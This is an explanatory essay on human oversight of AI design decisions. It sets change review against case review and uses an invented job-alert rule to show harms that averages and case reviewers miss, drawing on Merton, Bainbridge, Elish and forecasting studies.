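# Human oversight of consequential AI design decisions: where people err and how organisations can guard against it

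## What counts as a design decision, and where people can check it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Employers, hospitals, banks and welfare agencies use AI to make or suggest decisions about people, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. People usually picture oversight as someone checking a single output, such as a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis or an official reviewing a suggested refusal of benefits. By then, the system's builders have already chosen what it should aim for, whom it should leave out and where its cut-offs lie.

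A design decision is a choice about how an AI system works that affects many later outcomes at once. Examples include choices about its objective, training data, threshold, exclusion rule, test or release. A downstream consequence is an effect on people that appears after a change is in use, and often the team doesn't measure it.

### How one choice settles thousands of outcomes

In the UK in 2020, for example, the exams regulator Ofqual standardised GCSE and A-level grades with an algorithm that drew on each school's past results. About 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and a student's grade could fall without anyone making a decision about that student. The school's past results were a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about, in this case what that year's students would have achieved. *Human Oversight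 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes this episode among many others.

An objective has the same reach. If a streaming company tells its engineers to raise the minutes of music people play, every later recommendation leans that way, and podcasts may lose listeners even though no one intended it. Thresholds are less visible, but moving one changes every borderline result. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, normally tunes its model to prefer false positives (flagging something that turns out not to matter) over false negatives (missing something that does). Its user research then found that some customers wanted the opposite, according to the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission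 (PDPC).

Rules that sort or exclude people apply to whole categories. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 that put each jobseeker into one of three groups, based on data such as age, education and work history. The group determined how much support the person could get. An exclusion rule goes further and gives some people nothing.

Even the choice of whom to include in an experiment is a design decision. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, gives a hypothetical example in which group A hardly uses the site, group B uses it more and group C uses it most. A team tests a feature on B and C only, and B's use goes up. Inequality falls within the experiment but probably rises across the whole site, because A is now further behind. The team can't learn this from its test because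 it left A out. Release, the last decision in the chain, then extends the feature's effects from the test group to everybody.

These decisions come quickly. LinkedIn was running hundreds of experiments a day in 2022, according to *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022). Some companies now let AI agents do much of the work of proposing, coding and testing changes. *AgentX* (2026), by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports that three such agent "workers" turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. Kuaishou is describing its own product, but if its figures are roughly right, the number of design decisions no longer depends on how many engineers are available to think about them.

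### Change review and case review

People can check a system at two points. In change review, they check a proposed change to the system before or during its release. In case review, they check one decision or recommendation the system has produced. In the Ofqual example, change reviewers would have asked whether a school's past results are a fair stand-in for a student's own work, and case reviewers would have asked whether a particular student's C should be a B.

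Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight stops or corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data over days or weeks, and leads to recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system. They also add a compliance layer, for officers who enforce rules and contracts. They treat monitoring fairness between groups as systemic oversight, because it concerns many decisions taken together. However, their systemic overseer mostly responds to a system already in use, whereas a change reviewer can act before the change reaches anyone.

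The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, since the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. That seems right when a reviewer has a wrong output in front of them, but it is less convincing for a bad design decision. The reviewer would have to make the same correction thousands of times, and some of the harm may never produce an output to correct. The EDPS also warns against treating reviewers as a safety net for a defective system.

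### "In", "on" and "over" the loop

Much writing on oversight uses a different vocabulary, in which a person is in, on or over "the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the clearest definitions. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate, such as someone who must approve an action before a computer takes it, and the person on the loop to a switch, such as someone who has a limited time to veto an action the computer will otherwise take. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even when it has become routine, so a person can be in the loop without examining decisions carefully.

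"Over the loop" adds little to this. The PDPC treats it as a synonym for "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can take control or adjust the settings, like a driver using satellite navigation. It puts Suade's choice between false positives and false negatives under the same heading. For design decisions, this combines two different jobs, choosing a setting in advance and watching for malfunctions. Baum and Laux separate them and call the first "anticipatory" oversight. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, although a person can set its sensitivity in advance and revise it later.

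These terms mean little unless one specifies which decision the person is in the loop for. Baum and Laux make this point about cars, and it applies directly here. A manager who must approve a release is in the loop for the release, but not for the many individual decisions that follow from it. A company could truthfully describe that arrangement as having "a human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this sort of use in *Humanwashing*, because the phrase suggests safety while obscuring what the human's involvement achieves. Asking whether a person reviews the change to the system or the individual cases avoids most of this confusion.

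### A/B tests, averages and guardrails

Online companies often decide whether to release a change by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

Decisions usually depend on the average effect, which is the difference between the mean results of the two versions. It can be zero even when some users are worse off. Saint-Jacques and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that has ten users, each visiting once a day. A new feature doubles total visits. Everyone may now visit twice a day, or some users may visit more than four times as often while others visit less than before. A standard results page shows the same average in both cases.

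Companies protect themselves with guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not worsen beyond a set limit if a change is to go ahead. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how the music service Spotify tests them. If δ is the average effect on the guardrail and *m* is the largest loss the company will tolerate, the test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large (δ ≤ −*m*), and the change passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The paper's basic rule requires at least one success metric to improve and every guardrail to pass. It gives the example of an experiment meant to raise minutes of music played, with podcast minutes as the guardrail.

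This helps guard against improving one product at the expense of another. It does little to protect a minority of users, because the guardrail is normally an average too. Guardrails also don't always block a change outright. In Kuaishou's system, severe deterioration blocks a change, but moderate deterioration sends it to human review, and it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough. The system also combines several business goals into one score, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

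Kuaishou also uses staged release, where a change goes to a small share of users first and expands only if set conditions are met. The protection depends on what those conditions measure. If engineers check only for technical instability, a stable system that stops serving some people will pass every stage.

### An invented example: the job-alert rule

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A job site sends alerts about new vacancies to all of its 1,000,000 users. Over a month, 20% of users apply for at least one job. The site's engineers build a model that scores how likely each user is to reply to an alert, and they propose a new rule that sends alerts only to users who score as likely to reply. They try it on a test arm of 50,000 users, while a control arm of the same size keeps the old rule.

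The application rate rises to 21% for the 90% of users who still get alerts and falls to 11% for the other 10%, whose alerts stop.

| Group | Users in test arm | Applicants expected under old rule | Applicants under new rule | Change in applicants on full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts continue | 45,000 | 9,000 (20%) | 9,450 (21%) | +9,000 |
| Alerts stop | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 550 (11%) | −9,000 |
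| Everyone | 50,000 | 10,000 (20.0%) | 10,000 (20.0%) | 0 |

The average effect on applications is exactly zero. If the effects in the test hold for the whole site, every figure grows twentyfold on full release, and 9,000 fewer people in the losing group apply for a job. The effects might not hold in a real labour market, because the 900,000 people who still get alerts would compete with one another for the same vacancies.

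Suppose the team measures success by the share of alerts that get a reply. That share will rise almost automatically, even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the rule drops the people least likely to reply. Suppose the team has also sensibly set a guardrail that allows the overall application rate to fall by at most half a percentage point. With 50,000 users in each arm and no difference in application rate between them, the data rule out a fall that large at the usual 5% significance level. The rule therefore passes the guardrail, improves the success metric and is ready for release.

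More elaborate statistics on the same column of data would not reveal the loss. Each user either applied or did not, so both versions produce the same list of 10,000 ones and 40,000 zeros. Any measure of spread or inequality calculated from that list alone will be identical for both. The loss appears only when somebody splits the users into groups, as LinkedIn did when it compared well-connected and poorly connected members in a real test of job notifications.

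Choosing which groups to split by can be hard. Friedberg and colleagues note that an analyst has to specify a group before calculating the effect on it. They also describe a method that searches the data for affected groups automatically, but in practice it often cannot identify any with confidence. The job site's task is easier because its own rule defines the group that loses alerts. The engineers can score the control arm with the same model, pick out the 5,000 or so users there who would have lost their alerts, and compare them with the 5,000 who did. The gap is nine percentage points, more than twelve times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone), so the team would miss it only if nobody asked for the comparison.

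### What a case reviewer on the job site can see

Suppose the site employs a case reviewer, who checks each alert in a queue to see whether the vacancy is real and suits the user. Two rates measure how well the reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. A manager can measure the catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue.

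Even if this reviewer had a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of zero on everything in the queue, the losing group would still have 9,000 fewer applicants. The queue contains only alerts that the site sent, and the 100,000 people in that group received none, so none of them appear in it. Hiring more reviewers or giving each alert more time would not change this. Seeded errors would not expose the gap either if the manager seeds only bad alerts.

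Showing the reviewer the unsent alerts too helps less than one would expect. Of every 100 people in the losing group, 20 would have applied under the old rule and 11 do under the new one. The other 89 records are all of people who did not apply, which is true of most people on the site in any month, and the reviewer cannot tell from them who would have applied after getting an alert. An unsent alert might look odd in a particular case, such as that of a user who has just lost a job, but the reviewer needs the control arm to see that the group's application rate fell from 20% to 11%.

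This failure may look like automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to do nothing when none is given, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt. In a 1992 flight-simulator study, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came. For example, a pilot may miss a drift in altitude shown on the altimeter because the autopilot gives no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also distinguishes weak bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong bias, where the person knows of it and follows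 the machine anyway.

Both kinds of error could happen on the job site. A reviewer who approves an alert for a night-shift job when the user's note "days only" is on the same screen commits an error of commission. If users have written in to report that their alerts have stopped, and the reviewer leaves the messages unread because the system has raised no flag, that is an error of omission. But Jovchevski and colleagues insist that a lapse counts as a bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible, and a reviewer who has only a queue of sent alerts has no such evidence. Training that reviewer to be more sceptical of the system would not help. The loss can be seen by comparing the groups in the A/B test data, which the team deciding on the release already has.

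## What theory predicts about foresight and review

Theories about why people miss harms like the one on the job site are much older than modern AI. Some concern what people fail to foresee when they design a change, and others concern what people miss when they monitor a running automated system.

### Merton's five causes

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the best-known account of why designers and others fail to foresee the effects of their deliberate actions. Merton named five causes. The unanticipated effects he described can be good or bad.

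The most obvious cause is ignorance. Merton included cases where people could have learned more but had to act first. Before the job site runs its test, nobody knows how much an alert changes a user's chance of applying for a job. The model instead scores the chance of a reply, but someone who never replies may still learn from the alerts which firms are hiring and apply to them directly. After the test, the team can no longer claim ignorance of this effect. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity separately from ignorance. Competition for vacancies after a full release is a case of complexity, because a team could know the effect on every user in the test and still not predict that competition.

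Error is bad reasoning from what people already know. Merton's typical case is habit, where people assume that what worked before will work again. If the site had earlier stopped sending duplicate alerts and nobody was worse off, the team might assume that the new rule would do no harm either.

Merton's third cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting an immediate result so much that one doesn't consider any others. If a team's bonuses depend on the share of alerts that get a reply, its members have little reason to ask about users who get no alerts. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, call many such harms "willfully unforeseen", meaning that nobody did the proper analysis that would have found them. They note that companies reward employees for local benefits, and that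 developers are often far removed from the people affected, who would spot many of the harms easily. This is plausible, but they support it with examples such as mortgage approval and automated hiring, not with measurements. One could test the role of incentives by comparing teams rewarded on a single metric with teams rewarded on several. If both missed equally many harms outside their metrics, incentives would be a poor explanation.

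People also overlook consequences when they think an action is right in itself. Merton called this fourth cause "basic values" and gave the Protestant ethic as an example. Believers worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and the wealth they built up then undermined their frugality. Engineers who believe that unwanted messages are disrespectful may see sending fewer alerts as an improvement by definition.

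The last cause is the self-defeating prediction. People who learn of a prediction about themselves may change their behaviour and make it false. If the site announces that it will stop alerts to users who are unlikely to reply, some users will reply to everything, and a reply will no longer indicate interest. If the site announces nothing, a self-fulfilling prediction seems more likely. Users whose alerts stop will apply for fewer jobs, and if engineers train the next model on that record, it may score them even lower. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, describe a similar effect in software that predicts reoffending. Biased predictions lead to harsher penalties for a community, which reduce its members' opportunities and so reinforce the statistics behind the bias.

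Merton's list of five causes as a whole is hard to refute with data, because almost any surprise can be matched to one of them afterwards. The list is more useful for choosing a remedy. For example, a better test helps against ignorance but does little when a team prefers not to look for problems.

### Failures of imagination

Sileno and his co-authors distinguish bugs from design faults, which arise when designers fail to consider a scenario. They call design faults inescapable because the real environment is always richer than any model of it. In their example, someone asks a planning program to catch as many fish as possible with as little effort as possible, and it proposes fishing with bombs. A person who reads the plan will reject it and add a constraint. The job-alert rule is harder to catch because it looks harmless. Even if every team will miss something, this team might still have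 caught the fault in that rule.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) diagnose the problem more specifically as a "failure of imagination", a phrase the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used for forecasts too limited to capture what actually happens. They argue that well-researched checklists don't prevent such failures, because they tend to be general and often ignore differences between technologies, uses and the people affected. A checklist may even make things worse by limiting the kinds of harm people consider.

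Boyarskaya and her co-authors draw their evidence from the "broader impact" statements that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, asked researchers to include with their papers in 2020. They read 35 of the papers. Some authors treated a technical advance as a social benefit, or left others to deal with misuse. One statement said that a failure of the method might confuse engineers but would have no negative ethical or societal consequences. Boyarskaya and her co-authors also stress that a system can affect people who don't use it, such as an academic whom students rate on a website.

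A general checklist for the job site might include whether personal data is secure and whether the model works equally well for men and women. The team could truthfully answer yes to both. To find the group that loses out, the team needs to ask about this particular rule, such as who will stop receiving something and what they were using it for. Asking this might also lead the team to employers whose vacancies suit people who rarely reply.

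This argument applies more to general lists than to all lists, since a company could put "who will stop receiving something?" on its form. The evidence is also thin. The 35 papers were those online before a workshop deadline, they describe research and not product changes, and Boyarskaya and colleagues did not test whether their own approach finds more harms. They present the link between missed harms and poor imagination as a conjecture. An experiment could test it by giving some reviewers a general list and others questions written for the specific change under review, then counting the harms each group named that later occurred. If reviewers with the general list did as well, the case against general lists would fail.

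Timing is also a problem. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology, which is that nobody can foresee the need for change while a technology is easy to change, and by the time the need is apparent, change is expensive. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US standards institute NIST, which found that correcting a software error after release cost 30 times as much as correcting it at the design stage. A/B tests and staged releases ease the dilemma by providing evidence from real users while the team can still cheaply reverse the change, but they can't reveal effects that appear only at full scale, such as competition for the same vacancies.

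### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why it is difficult for the people monitoring a system to catch what its designers missed. She was a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, and she also drew examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including checking the automation.

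Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge cites studies from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and presumably they can tick a box marked "reviewed" just as inattentively.

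Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company uses a computer because it decides better than a person can, the person has no obvious basis for saying which of its decisions are wrong. She calls checking them an "impossible task". The problem is smaller when the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as a note from the user saying "days only".

Her account implies that case reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, as a shift goes on, and as reviewers lose practice at making the decisions themselves. A steady catch rate under all of these conditions would be evidence against her account. The half-hour limit may not apply to case review, however, because her operators watched continuous processes in which nothing might happen for hours, while a case reviewer has something new to read every minute.

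Bainbridge's remedies include alarms, a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow. She warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting the system. Organisations can seed a few errors to measure reviewers' catch rate, but seeding many might similarly teach reviewers to override correct decisions.

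### When case review raises accuracy

Whether review helps depends on the system's error rate as well as on the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Before review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. The reviewer leaves a share 1 − *f* of the correct decisions alone and corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, so:

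accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*·*d*

Subtracting 1 − *e* gives the change due to review, *e*·*d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if *e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, that is, if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for a method that overrides a majority vote, and calls the corrections rescues and the spoiled decisions regressions.

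Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong decisions and reverses 3% of correct ones. Here is what happens to 10,000 cases at different error rates:

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 240 | 80% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 400 | 270 | 90% | 91.3% |
| 5% | 200 | 285 | 95% | 94.15% |
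| 1% | 40 | 297 | 99% | 96.43% |

The reviewer reduces total errors only when the system's error rate *e* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 7% here, and adds errors below that rate. A higher catch rate lowers this threshold but cannot remove it. With a 5% error rate and the same false override rate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors to correct more decisions than they spoil. At a 1% error rate even a perfect catch rate would not be enough, because the reviewer would correct 100 errors and spoil 297 correct decisions.

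Experiments cannot refute this arithmetic, but they can show which side of the crossover real reviewers are on. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives an example from lie detection. People who saw predictions from a model that was about 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. The formula implies that they reversed between 16% and 27% of the model's correct judgments, whatever their catch rate was.

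### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions, in which reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. A reviewer choosing among ten job categories can replace one wrong answer with another, so the catch rate should then count only the cases that end up correct.

It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 refusals of a benefit, of which 5% are wrong. At the rates in the table, they restore the benefit to 200 eligible people and grant it to 285 ineligible ones. Accuracy falls, but an agency may still want the review if it thinks wrongly refusing someone is more than 1.425 times as bad as wrongly paying someone. If the reviewers' mistakes are worse than the ones they correct, review can do harm even when it raises accuracy.

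The least realistic assumption is probably that *d* and *f* stay constant. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained people to judge pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. People missed under 10% of the false matches that occurred at a lenient setting, and over 20% of those that occurred at a strict one. Boredom and deference to the machine can't explain this difference, because everyone saw the same mix of pairs without the systems' verdicts. The false matches from the strict setting were harder to see. Improving a system can therefore reduce the value of review in two ways, because fewer errors remain and those that do are harder to detect.

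A system's settings may also affect how much it influences reviewers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who receive a risk score for each defendant. Lowering the threshold made the tool recommend detention more often, but reduced its influence on the judges' decisions. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about judges' behaviour, so it is not evidence about real judges. But if real judges do behave this way, a catch rate measured before the threshold changes may be wrong afterwards.

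The formula also assumes that the reviewer sees every case. Often another program selects the cases. The catch rate is then the share of errors that reach the reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer corrects, so it is zero for the job site's unsent alerts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-benefits programme. If the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. Better flagging does not help with types of error that the AI cannot detect.

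Selection can also help the reviewer. Suppose the system with a 5% error rate flags 2,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and 400 of its 500 errors are among them, an error rate of 20%. A reviewer who checks only those decisions corrects 160 errors and introduces 48 new ones. Overall accuracy rises to 96.12%, whereas reviewing everything would have cut it to 94.15%. This works only if the flags are a good guide to where the errors are.

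Reviewers also contribute in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although procedures and automation depend on it. If a reviewer notices the same strange refusal ten times and tells the engineers, that report may do more good than all the reviewer's individual corrections, but *d* and *f* would not measure its benefit.

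### Less than a minute per case

A manager also influences the catch rate by setting the workload. A reviewer with 500 cases in an eight-hour day has 57.6 seconds to open each file, read it, decide and record the decision, or about 50 seconds with an hour of breaks. If a proper reading takes five minutes, one person working without breaks can manage 96 cases a day, so 500 cases need more than five people.

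Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who had to act quickly without that preparation could rely only on minimal information. A case reviewer with 58 seconds is in a similar position. They can check whether a form is complete, but they can hardly phone the applicant or look for evidence the system never had, which is how a person is most likely to improve the decision.

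A reviewer who checks 500 cases a day needs 20 working days for 10,000 cases. Spending those 20 days on only the 2,000 doubtful cases would allow nearly five minutes for each. If reviewers miss errors because they are rushed, more time should raise the catch rate. If it doesn't, it is more likely that the file lacks the evidence or that the reviewer can't judge it, and hiring more reviewers will achieve little. An organisation can test this by varying the daily quota and planting the same errors at each level.

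### Moral crumple zones

When review fails publicly, people will ask who was responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that blame often lands on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she writes, the operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

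One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error, meaning error by the operators.

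Elish sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless. But her job was to watch a system that usually needed no help and take over immediately when it did, and Bainbridge had already argued that people cannot do this reliably.

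Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain.

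Her account implies that case reviewers are most exposed to blame when a failure is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to stop it. If a fraudulent vacancy gets through the job site's queue and someone loses their savings, the reviewer who approved it in 58 seconds is easy to blame. The company can then dismiss the reviewer and keep the quota. The 9,000 missing applicants are more like the early Therac-25 patients, since the harm is gradual and the reviewer cannot see it. Possibly nobody would be blamed for that harm.

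Elish's cases can't show how common the pattern is, because she chose them to illustrate the idea and was mainly interested in American perceptions of blame. A fairer test would take a large sample of failures, chosen without regard to who got the blame, and compare each person's control over the outcome with the penalty they suffered. If designers and managers were penalised in proportion to their control, Elish's account would be wrong as a general claim. Ben Green has since criticised policies that require human oversight on grounds related to hers.

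## How well people predict the effects of a change

Theories like Merton's explain why a team might fail to foresee what a change will do, but not how often this happens or how large the mistakes are. Forecasting studies measure both by asking people to predict an experiment's result before they see it, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Nearly all of these studies are about average effects, which are much easier to score than harm to a particular group.

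### 208 experts and a button-pressing task

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested how well academic economists and psychologists could forecast the results of a large online experiment. Nearly 10,000 workers pressed "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The experiment had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. One version offered a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points, while others delayed the bonus, gave it to charity or told workers how well other people had done. About 550 workers did each version, so the average scores were precise.

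The experts saw the average scores for three versions (no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points) and predicted the averages for the other 15. They could try the task themselves, and the researchers offered cash prizes for accuracy. These conditions made prediction easier. A team planning a new exclusion rule often has no results from similar rules to start from, and may not have agreed on which outcome to predict.

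Of the 314 experts invited, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. A typical expert was wrong by 169 points per version, or about 8% of the average score. The average of all 208 forecasts was wrong by only 93 points, which was better than 96% of the individual experts. Small groups captured most of this improvement:

| Number of forecasts averaged | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
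| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose all forecasters share an error *b*, and their individual errors around it are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of *n* forecasts is then *b*² + σ²/*n*. Asking more people shrinks the second term but does not change *b*, which is why the figures in the table level off. This is also a reason for a team to collect forecasts privately before discussing them, since people who have heard the boss's guess are less likely to make independent mistakes.

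More eminent experts did not make better predictions. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, although the experts had expected the most cited among them to do best. Those who had published on the topic of a particular version, or had used the same online platform for research, were no more accurate either. PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

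DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. The undergraduates were somewhat worse than the experts at predicting how many points each version would produce, and the online workers were much worse because they consistently guessed too low. But all the groups were about equally good at ranking the versions from least to most effective. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, against 0.83 for the experts. A company that only wants to know which of several designs will work best may therefore be able to rely on a group of lay people. A guardrail requires accurate predictions of size, because the team needs to know whether a loss will be larger than, say, half a percentage point.

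Past accuracy was a better guide than credentials to who would forecast well. Non-experts whose forecast for one simple incentive was 100 points more accurate were about 30 points more accurate on the other versions, compared with only 9 points for experts. An organisation that runs A/B tests could record its reviewers' forecasts and learn within months whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### Predicting where results will differ

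A reviewer often has to judge whether a result from one group or setting will hold in another. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) repeated an experiment with changes to its design, including who took part, the country and culture, the task and the measure of output. They also asked 70 behavioural experts to predict how much such changes would matter. The original results replicated almost perfectly. They were also fully stable across demographic groups, which the experts had not expected. Pope told Chicago Booth, his business school, that the experts had "at best, a mixed record" in their predictions.

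The experts expected demographic differences that were not there. Likewise, a team that relies on a reviewer's hunch about which users will react badly to a change may check the wrong group. Teams can't conclude from this that they can stop checking groups, because everyone in a given version of the button-pressing task got the same offer, whereas the job site's new rule deliberately treats 10% of users differently.

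### Forecasters compared with "no effect"

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, set a lower bar. He took five forecasting studies with 640 behavioural scientists in total, including the button-pressing study, and compared their predictions with deliberately crude rules. In three of the studies, the rule was that the intervention would do nothing at all. These three and a fourth, on whether published psychology findings would replicate, show the same bias:

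| What the scientists predicted | Average forecast | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a nudge | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase in a target behaviour in government nudge trials (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Chance that a published psychology study replicates | 54% | 32% |

In the first three, predicting zero effect gave a smaller squared error than the scientists' forecasts. Experience helped little, if at all. In the government trials, even forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points on average.

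In the button-pressing study, Bowen's crude rule was a straight line through the three results the experts had already seen. It considered only pay and did about as well as the individual economists. This doesn't necessarily contradict DellaVigna and Pope's favourable verdict on the experts, because they were most impressed by the average forecast, while Bowen scored individual ones. The better version of his line had a squared error equivalent to missing every score by about 186 points. The average forecast missed by 93, so it would probably have beaten the line by a wide margin.

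In the other three studies, however, averaging the forecasts would still have left them less accurate than predicting zero. In the gym study, forecasters overestimated the effect by 2.32 visits on average. The square of that, 5.4, is almost 90% of their total squared error of 6.0, so nearly all of the error was shared and would have remained after averaging. In the flu and government studies, the shared overestimate alone also gives a larger squared error than predicting zero, though the flu figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 forecasters.

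Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the intervention and forget work schedules, the weather and everything else that affects whether someone goes to the gym. He also notes that the tasks were probably harder than average, because researchers tend to study questions without obvious answers. Both points apply to product changes. If a team overestimates a benefit in the same way, it will accept drawbacks that the real benefit does not justify. A sensible reviewer would ask whether the change would still be worth making if its benefit were a third of the forecast.

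### How many tested ideas work

Technology companies provide less direct evidence. Engineers usually build and test a change only if they think it has a reasonable chance of helping, so the share of tested ideas that succeed partly reflects how good their judgement is. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published success rates. About 33% of tested ideas improved the main measure at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. At Microsoft, a third of ideas improved the metric they targeted, a third made no significant difference and a third made it significantly worse (Microsoft slides, 2009).

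Kohavi and his co-authors call these figures ballpark estimates because companies count successes differently. A team can also have a low success rate and still forecast well. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions*, whose author sells access to A/B test data, argues that someone could correctly predict a long series of failures, and that products become harder to improve once a company has found the obvious improvements. A team may also knowingly test long shots because testing takes little effort. The rates do show that a product team's approval is weak evidence that a change will help, and Microsoft's figures show that an approved change can easily do damage, even to the metric it was meant to improve.

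Tests correct many of these mistakes, but the successes they identify are not all real. Let *s* be the share of ideas that truly work and *p* the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting an idea that works. At the usual 5% significance level, an idea with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues use this to calculate the share of apparent successes that are false:

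false share = 0.025(1 − *s*) / [0.025(1 − *s*) + *p*·*s*]

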